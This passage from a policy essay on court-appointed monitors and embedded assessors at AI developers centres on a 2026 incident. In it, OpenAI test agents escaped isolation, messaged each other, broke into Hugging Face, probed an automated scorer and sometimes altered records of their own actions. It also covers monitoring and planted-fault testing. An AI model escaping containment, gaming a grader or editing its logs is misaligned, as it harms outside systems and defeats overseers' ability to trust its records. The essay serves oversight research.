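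METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities, and OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards. They have not verified the patches. A monitor appointed for two years could test them later.

### What the November agreements allow

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations. Their tasks differ considerably:

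- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. They are to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers' control, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two sides have also tentatively agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
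- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is to help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of an assessor's contract. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, devices and desks. OpenAI approves each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce controls the text of its report, except that OpenAI may ask for redactions of non-public information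 and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee receives the full version.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limitation, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but badly on an internal one, the public would learn only about the released models. The committee, which has the power to act, would learn both results.

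UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

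Apollo also cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Suppose the pump maker had an assessor on these terms, and the engineer told the assessor that her manager had graded the alarm fault "minor" to meet a deadline. The assessor could check the fault log if the contract covered it, but the log would not show why the manager chose that grade. The public might read only that the company had declined to confirm a statement.

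This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken claims by employees. But it gives OpenAI more control than Carnival had, because the judge in Carnival's case published the monitor's reports and kept employees' names private.

### How the terms compare with a monitor's

The table sets these terms beside those of a monitor under a Justice Department settlement agreement.

| | Appointed monitor | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
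|---|---|---|
| Selection | The company nominates candidates; prosecutors interview them and must approve the choice | OpenAI agrees terms with each organisation and approves Transluce's staff |
| Payment | The company pays, within a budget that prosecutors approve | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing and equipment |
| Access to staff | Staff at every level, if the design works | For Apollo, authorised staff; it can suggest others |
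| Access to records | Whatever bears on the offence and the reforms | Agreed models, tests, training records and documents |
| Length of stay | Usually 18 to 36 months | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Publication | Reports go to the company and prosecutors, and seldom become public | Public reports, which OpenAI can ask to redact |
| After a bad finding | The company may reject the advice, but prosecutors learn of it and can extend the term or revive the charges | OpenAI decides what to do; Transluce can take disputes to the Foundation's committee |

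The assessors can report more publicly than corporate monitors, whose work outsiders can seldom judge. Apollo and Transluce can tell the public which questions they could not answer and why, and regulators, investors and rivals can read the same reports.

The monitor has the advantage in the last row because its report goes to an authority that can punish the company, while an assessor's goes to readers who mostly cannot. The Safety and Security Committee is the exception, but it belongs to the Foundation that controls OpenAI, and its members may hesitate to stop a release based on a six-week study. An official who reads a public report could also open an investigation. That possibility gives the assessor more influence, but it also gives OpenAI's lawyers a reason to seek redactions, especially now that California is using the company's own disclosures against it.

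How long assessors stay matters because safety decisions are infrequent. Suppose a developer releases an important model every 12 weeks. A six-week visit would have an even chance of including a release, a four-month visit would include one or two, and an average monitorship of 31 months would include about 11. Assessors can study past releases in the records, but they can't watch executives decide whether to delay them.

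### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read Slack, where staff message one another. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

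Slack messages would be especially useful for studying a safety decision, because formal documents usually record what a company decided, while messages are more likely to show who objected, how long the objection lasted and what the deadline was. Messages also contain private and irrelevant material, so a company has a fair reason not to hand over everything. It could still let an assessor search the channels about a particular release.

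METR's agreement also falls short of what METR had requested. In its October proposal, quoted by Mother Jones, METR said that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than the proposal. According to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example. The post welcomes the agreements but denies that they fulfil Altman's pledge.

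The same post's more fundamental criticism is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They mostly examine models, training runs and tests. An equivalent assessor at the pump maker would examine the pump and perhaps the equipment for testing alarms, but not the manager's control over fault grades. This limits how much the assessments can improve safety decisions, even with generous access. Transluce's follow-up, planned for early 2027, may come closer to such a check, because OpenAI intends to share information about how test results affect its release decisions.

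Three of the critics are safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, reportedly over how they shared information during an outside collaboration on safety. All three were closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and they said that the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They have a grievance, but they also know the company from the inside. The dismissals, fair or not, may make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

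OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila said the company expects "to deepen these relationships over time" and to share what it learns. OpenAI also said assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

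Events in 2026 partly support this reply. In June, METR needed OpenAI's approval for its whole post. In the summer visits, OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions. In November, it agreed that Apollo and Transluce could publicly explain how redactions had affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its working conditions an essential part of the agreement. However, the lack of standards does not explain why the evaluators' access is narrower than an employee's, because Altman himself had set employee-level access as the standard.

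The argument became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen also said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said the evaluators had the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused.

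Chen's choice of the largest run is defensible, since new kinds of misbehaviour may well appear there first. But Apollo has agreed to assess four claims, and evidence from one stage of training is directly relevant to only the first. To judge whether models have tried to undermine control during internal use, Apollo needs records of that use.

Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would embarrass OpenAI, but nothing in the published terms would stop the company from training or releasing its next model. By contrast, when the Federal Reserve limited Wells Fargo's growth, the limit stayed in place while there was doubt about the bank's reforms.

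### What an appointed monitor would need

A court or prosecutor appointing a monitor at an AI developer could borrow from these arrangements, but would have to solve three problems that seldom occur together in ordinary monitorships.

**Technical skill.** Tracing a model's escape from a test environment requires reading code, training records and alerts, and knowing which alerts staff should have taken seriously. Most corporate monitors are former prosecutors, and few of them could do this alone. People who test models, however, may have little experience of asking an executive how a launch bonus works. The judge in Carnival's case had one outsider to inspect ships and another to look for causes. At an AI developer, a technical team could test the safeguards while an investigator with experience of organisations traced how decisions were made.

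An unreleased model may be able to attack other computers, and a stolen copy would be valuable to a rival or a foreign government, so company devices, supervised rooms and limits on copying are reasonable security precautions. Escorts also improve security, but an escort who works for the company can see whom the monitor meets. A monitor could work under escort when handling models and interview staff in private.

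A monitor would need a government security clearance if the work involved classified information, for instance at a developer that supplies intelligence agencies. The clearance would not give the monitor a right to see trade secrets, so the appointment order would have to cover those separately. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff on legitimate grounds, but a company with the final say over who gets access could use the same grounds to keep out a persistent critic. Carnival used security rules to argue against unannounced audits. With an appointed monitor, the company could object and the judge or prosecutor could rule on the objection.

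**Independence in a small field.** Only a few organisations have the skill to assess frontier models, and many of them have reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Apollo has published joint research with OpenAI. The blog post by thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but it needs OpenAI's agreement for its next, deeper assessment. An assessor that depends on a developer for access may soften a report even if it receives no fee. Apollo complained publicly while it was still negotiating, which is evidence that this does not always happen.

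CNA reports that developers have the opposite worry, that assessors could carry secrets to rivals. This is plausible when the same few hundred people might work for either. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. The Justice Department's two-year ban on hiring a former monitor is stricter than a general promise. In AI, such a ban could deter some of the best candidates, because they would be giving up a large salary at one of very few possible employers. A monitorship would have to pay enough to make up for some of this.

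The authority could also choose the technical team and pay it from a fund that developers contribute to, much as researchers did in the Gujarat auditor trial. It would still have few candidates. If five organisations have the necessary skills and three have recently worked with the developer, a strict rule on conflicts of interest leaves two, and either might be busy assessing a rival. The authority may have to accept past ties that an organisation discloses, forbid new ones during the monitorship, and have a second team recheck part of the work.

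## Choosing a sanction when the failing process is hard to identify

Even a skilled and independent monitor needs to know what to look for. A judge who orders reform must specify what the company has to change, such as who grades fault reports. If nobody knows which routine failed, she may order the wrong change, or word the order so loosely that almost any change would satisfy it. A fine instead leaves the company to find the cause.

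But the company may identify the wrong process. If a court fined the pump maker after the silent alarm had harmed patients, the directors might buy a better battery sensor and retrain the engineers. Both changes would be sensible, but the launch manager could still grade the next fault "minor". The directors also have a reason to blame the sensor, since that is easier than admitting that a bonus scheme they approved was at fault.

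Two older theories would make the company look for the cause and then have an authority check how well it looked.

### Rules that make firms plan for their own failures

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. A regulator of infusion pumps could require a second alarm, set a maximum failure rate for alarms, or make each manufacturer work out how its alarms might fail and how it would notice. The paper calls this last approach management-based regulation. The case for it is strongest where regulators cannot easily measure results, and where firms differ so much or change so fast that no single method suits them all. Both conditions seem to hold for AI developers. Serious escapes are too rare to give a useful failure rate, and a method of isolating models may be out of date within months.

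Under American food-safety rules adopted in 1996, a meat processor must list the hazards at each stage of production, choose the points where it can control them, and set and monitor a limit at each point. When a reading falls outside the limit, the firm must find and eliminate the cause, act to prevent a recurrence, and keep the affected food off the market. If a refrigerator was too warm, the inspector has to judge whether the firm found out why, but she does not need to know the cause herself.

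Regulators can require firms to plan, to carry out their plans, or both. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires only a plan, yet about 80% of facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. But that law is aimed at changes that also save the firm money. Where safety costs money, firms may not carry out their plans.

Forcing firms to carry out whatever plans they choose to make can discourage them from planning. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a firm that sees a 10% chance that a study will reveal a way to gain $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the firm on average, so the firm will pay for it if it costs less than that. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a way to benefit the public, and that the regulator would then make the firm spend $2 million on it. The firm would now expect to lose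 $100,000 plus the cost of the study, so it would do better to skip the study. Arlen's objection to heavy fines on firms that police themselves follows the same logic. The remedy is to require the study too, and to let the regulator see how the firm did it.

California's SB 53 requires developers to make plans and follow them, but it lets them make vague promises. Coglianese and Lazer write that inspectors cannot enforce vague duties evenly, while detailed duties remove the flexibility that justifies this kind of rule. The food processor's duty to find the cause of every deviation is a useful compromise. A similar rule could require AI developers to explain every case in which a model escapes a test environment, even if nobody is hurt, without specifying how to build the environment.

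Someone with the right expertise still has to judge the explanation. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 audit which found that American meat inspectors, though present in every plant, typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the firms' plans. Their argument rests mainly on a model and three case studies, so it is more useful for deciding when to try such rules than for estimating how much harm they prevent.

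### Punishing a bad investigation

Another approach applies after a firm has offended. In *Corporations, Crime, and Accountability*, Fisse and Braithwaite (1993) address two failures of corporate punishment. Prosecutors often leave the individuals responsible alone, and nothing ensures that a punished company will hold them to account itself. Fisse and Braithwaite would have the authority require the company to investigate, report who was responsible, discipline those who deserve it and fix what went wrong. A company that did this well could expect lenient treatment, while one that did it badly would face heavier sanctions with each failure.

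The company's guilt would then depend partly on what it did after the offence. Fisse calls a failure at this stage "reactive fault". *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment* (Braithwaite, 2022) explains that the test is the company's good faith and what it does to right the wrong. This test suits cases where nobody knows the cause. A judge may not be able to tell why the engineer's report never reached the release meeting, but she can see that the company's investigators never asked who had graded it.

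An order to assign responsibility can also produce a scapegoat. *Varieties of Responsibility and Organizational Crime* (Braithwaite and Fisse, 1985) draws on interviews with 30 head-office executives to study how companies decide who should answer for wrongdoing. Some companies blame the person in charge whatever happened, some nominate someone in advance to take responsibility, and some look for whoever was at fault. The paper concludes that all of these can be unjust and ineffective when a group more or less made the decision together. Braithwaite's later article therefore extends the search to divisions of the company, directors, auditors and suppliers. Each should answer for its part, though not necessarily by being punished.

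The threatened penalty has to be large enough to make honest reporting worthwhile. Suppose an honest report would expose the company to $50 million in claims, and the authority recognises a dishonest report half the time. By Becker's condition, a dishonest report must cost the company more than $100 million when the authority catches it, claims included. Carnival let departments review draft reports about themselves, and changed this arrangement only after a second guilty plea.

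Braithwaite wants companies punished only as much as prevention requires. He thinks there is little evidence that deterrent punishment of companies works, and much stronger evidence for detecting offences and responding with a mixture of measures. He relies on a review by Schell-Busey and colleagues, but its data support only a cautious version of this claim.

### What may have failed before the Hugging Face attack

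In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards so that the test would show the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone without access to the internet. The agents found ways to exchange messages and get online, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that some earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner. The main events were:

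- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and also saw agents using the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a run of the cybersecurity test and found a message board, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after a shared software service had failed under the agents' activity, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it with some weaknesses closed.
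- On 7 July OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. The next day agents reached the internet again.
- On 19 July another alert led to an investigation, and a day later OpenAI connected its agents with the attack that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company overlooked several warnings or did not act on them.

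The outside researchers can confirm only part of this account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work as well as their messages, nearly all from 7 July onwards, so it is good evidence of what the agents did during the attack. It did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, and METR did not check OpenAI's report. Most of what outsiders know about the alerts and the training therefore comes from OpenAI. Its account is probably accurate where it embarrasses the company, but OpenAI chose what to leave out, and it describes the report as focused on technical lessons.

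| Possible cause | Established | Disputed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Agents got out of an environment that OpenAI intended to isolate | Whether OpenAI should have foreseen it, as California claims | Who accepted the risk, and whether anyone objected |
| Alert handling | Staff let the test continue after 27 June, and OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July | Whether these decisions were reasonable at the time | What the on-call staff knew, and whether they felt free to stop a run |
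| Training incentives | By OpenAI's own account, training sometimes rewarded cheating and probing of forbidden systems | What the agents wanted from Hugging Face | How much the rewards contributed, and whether anyone noticed them during training |
| Staffing | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | How many people were on call, with what skills and workload |
| Deadlines | Nothing specific | California's claim that OpenAI put speed ahead of safety | Whether a date influenced the decision to continue or resume |

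The handling of the alerts looks like the most promising place to start, because the security tool worked on 27 June. A court order for OpenAI to install more alarms would not have changed what happened next. The staff may have lacked the authority to stop the run, in which case they would need a clear right to stop tests. If they didn't understand what the message board meant, they would need an expert on call. If they were reluctant to delay someone's results, the decision would need to go to someone with no stake in the schedule.

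Information also failed to reach the leaders responsible for incident response. An internal team had seen a message board in May and responders had found one in June, yet OpenAI writes that its existence and significance "were not apparent" to those leaders in early July. This resembles the pump maker's release meeting, except that here nobody has shown why the information didn't reach them.

OpenAI and METR give different explanations for why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the required answers, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained those answers. If METR is right, hiding the solutions more carefully would have done little to prevent the attack.

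The design of the test is another process that may have failed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and some of those 198 were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them might have prevented this attack, but other tasks can become impossible when a file is missing or a tool breaks.

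The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no launch depended on it directly. This weakens the case that a deadline was the cause. But researchers have deadlines too, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. Only internal messages or interviews could show whether anyone was in a hurry.

### Why a quiet year proves little

If a court orders a repair and a year passes without an incident, the company will probably say that the repair worked. Suppose an unrepaired firm has one serious incident every two years on average, and that incidents come at random. Its chance of a clean year is

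*e*^(−0.5) ≈ 61%

An unrepaired firm has a 37% chance of two clean years in a row. If an official starts with even odds that the repair has worked, and knows that a successful repair would prevent every incident, she can be only 62% sure after one clean year. She would have to wait six years before an unrepaired firm had less than a 5% chance of a clean record, but federal probation for a felony lasts at most five.

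Planted faults, such as the realistic reports that an outsider could enter in the pump maker's fault log, give an answer much sooner. At an AI developer, the outsider could feed the monitoring system a false record of an agent leaving its test environment and watch whether staff notice and stop the run. A firm that catches 60% of such faults has about a 0.004% chance of catching 20 in a row. But a perfect score is a harsh standard even for a good firm:

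| Share of planted faults that the firm normally catches | Chance of catching all 20 | Chance of catching at least 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.004% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 41% |
| 95% | 36% | 98% |

With a pass mark of 17, nearly every excellent firm would pass and nearly every poor one would fail, but a mediocre firm would pass two times in five. The authority could plant more faults, or require a higher score where a single miss could be disastrous.

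These figures assume that each fault is a separate test. If all 20 look alike, staff who have learned to recognise one will catch the rest. The company also must not know when the tests are coming. Carnival knew when its audits were due and sent teams to prepare the ships. Some tests should arrive at night and at weekends, when fewer people are around to ask. Even a well-designed set covers only the kinds of failure that somebody thought of, so a high score is evidence about alert handling but gives little indication of whether the next model will behave in a new way.

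### Replaying the incident through new monitoring

OpenAI has tried a test of this kind on itself, using a monitoring system it has expanded since the July incident. In this system, automated reviewers examine a model's reasoning and actions and alert staff to signs of trouble. According to Business Today, when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

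This is good evidence that the new system can recognise what happened in July, but much weaker evidence that it would catch the next attack, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the attack and had studied the records closely. Outsiders could test the system more fairly with incidents from other developers, or with invented incidents that they keep secret from OpenAI.

A replay also tests the alarm but not the people who answer it, and on 27 June the people mattered more. How they respond depends partly on how often the alarm is wrong. Suppose a developer makes 100,000 runs a day, one of which is a real escape, and the monitor wrongly flags one ordinary run in a thousand. Staff would receive about 100 false alarms for every real one. They might soon start dismissing alerts quickly, and a replay of a single attack would not reveal this.

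Future agents may also be better at hiding their actions. METR found that agents had researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful alterations, all of them small. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see. An outside team could test whether that is still true of newer models.

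OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, whereas under the new rule staff would need a reason to let it continue. This may be a more important fix than the monitoring, though OpenAI can relax the rule at any time. A court could make the rule binding, and a monitor could test it with planted alerts.

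A real case in September gives some support to both changes. A model in training reached the live internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Because nobody had prepared this case, it is better evidence of how quickly OpenAI can now react than the replay is. It also shows that containment had failed again. Detecting one escape doesn't show how many the system misses, since OpenAI might not know about those.

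### An order to write before the cause is known

A judge could combine these ideas into a sequence of orders without first knowing the cause. In a civil case such as California's suit against OpenAI, where probation is not available, she could put similar terms in an injunction. She could impose the fine for the harm itself at any point.

1. Preserve the records. The company must keep its logs, copies of the models, staff messages, on-call schedules and release calendar. Engineers often have to wipe or rebuild affected machines after a break-in, so they need to copy the evidence first. This would be a condition of probation from the first day, with a heavy fine for destroying records.
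2. Find the cause. The company investigates itself, as Fisse and Braithwaite propose, and a monitor with a technical team checks the work and can question staff in private. Each day that the company withholds records or witnesses would bring a further fine.
3. Restrict the dangerous activity in the meantime. A probation condition could allow cybersecurity tests of the most capable models only on disconnected machines, with someone on duty who can stop them. This should begin on the same day as the preservation of records.
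4. Test the repair. The monitor plants faults and watches what staff do. The company could recover part of its fine for a good result, as in Jennings's proposal.
5. Lift the restriction. The company has to show that the repair works, much as Wells Fargo did before its growth limit ended. The judge should announce the tests and the pass mark in advance and promise a decision within a fixed time, so that the company knows what will satisfy her.
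6. Check again later. A year after the restriction ends, the monitor or a new team repeats the tests without warning. If the company fails, the restriction returns, and the company pays a further fine that the judge had suspended.

The investigation is the hardest part to arrange. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such inquiries to ask whether the misbehaviour goes back to particular training runs, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably deal with the causes. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. A court would also need to ask who was on call, who could stop the test, and what those people expected to happen if they did.

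METR's investigation fell well short of this. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove any non-public information from the published version. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, asked for the level of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American transport accidents. The commenter also proposed that the law require such an inquiry after any sufficiently serious incident. A court order could grant this access in a single case without a new law.

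Sometimes an investigation can't determine which of several explanations is right. The judge can then order a repair for each, provided the repairs are cheap. If nobody can establish why staff let the test continue on 27 June, she could give the on-call team a clear right to stop any test, put a specialist in model behaviour on call and have someone outside the research team approve restarts. One or two of these repairs might prove unnecessary. Before ordering an expensive repair, such as rebuilding the entire research network, she should wait for stronger evidence or ask for a trial in one part of the company.

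### Near-miss reports and the cost of waiting

One objection is that all this would teach companies to keep quiet about near misses. METR's researchers acknowledge in a footnote that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They stand by their conclusions, but say this concern affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. A court can order an investigation without the company's invitation, but it has to know that there was an incident.

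Companies do sometimes report themselves under threat of punishment. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found that self-reporting featured in almost a quarter of sanctioned foreign-bribery cases where the source of detection was known. This figure does not show how many companies found bribes and said nothing. It is also easier for staff to persuade themselves that an AI agent's brief escape didn't matter than that a bribe didn't.

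A company should be punished more heavily for hiding a near miss than for the near miss itself, as with faults hidden from a monitor. Suppose a company expects the inquiry after a report to cost it $1 million, and thinks a hidden near miss has a 10% chance of being discovered. Hiding the near miss saves it money on average unless the penalty for hiding exceeds $10 million. Under a $1 million cap like the one in SB 53, the expected penalty would be only $100,000.

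A company that promptly reported a near miss could be exempt from a fine for it but still have to find the cause. The exemption should not cover harm to outsiders, or a fault that the company had already found and not fixed. Otherwise a developer that saved money by repeatedly running careless tests could profit from the leniency, as firms can in the model of Admati and colleagues. Individual engineers also need protection, because if they are afraid to record near misses, the company cannot report them.

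The other objection is that restrictions slow useful work, including work on safety. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test meant to measure dangerous abilities before release. Banning all such tests would leave everyone, including OpenAI, knowing less about OpenAI's models. The restriction should therefore apply to the conditions of the test, such as a connection to shared services, and still let the developer run it more safely.

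A regulator can compare the cost of a restriction with the harm it might prevent. A firm that has one serious incident every two years has about a 1% chance of one in any given week. If a broad restriction costs $5 million a week and would certainly prevent the incident, its expected benefit exceeds its cost only if the incident would do more than $500 million of harm. For a narrow restriction that costs $200,000 a week, the threshold is $20 million of prevented harm. If there is an even chance that the firm has already fixed the problem, both thresholds double.

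OpenAI imposed a restriction of this kind on itself. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the attack, and it decides case by case which work may resume and under what safeguards. A court could start with the same restriction, narrow it as the investigation ruled out causes, and prevent the company from ending it on its own.
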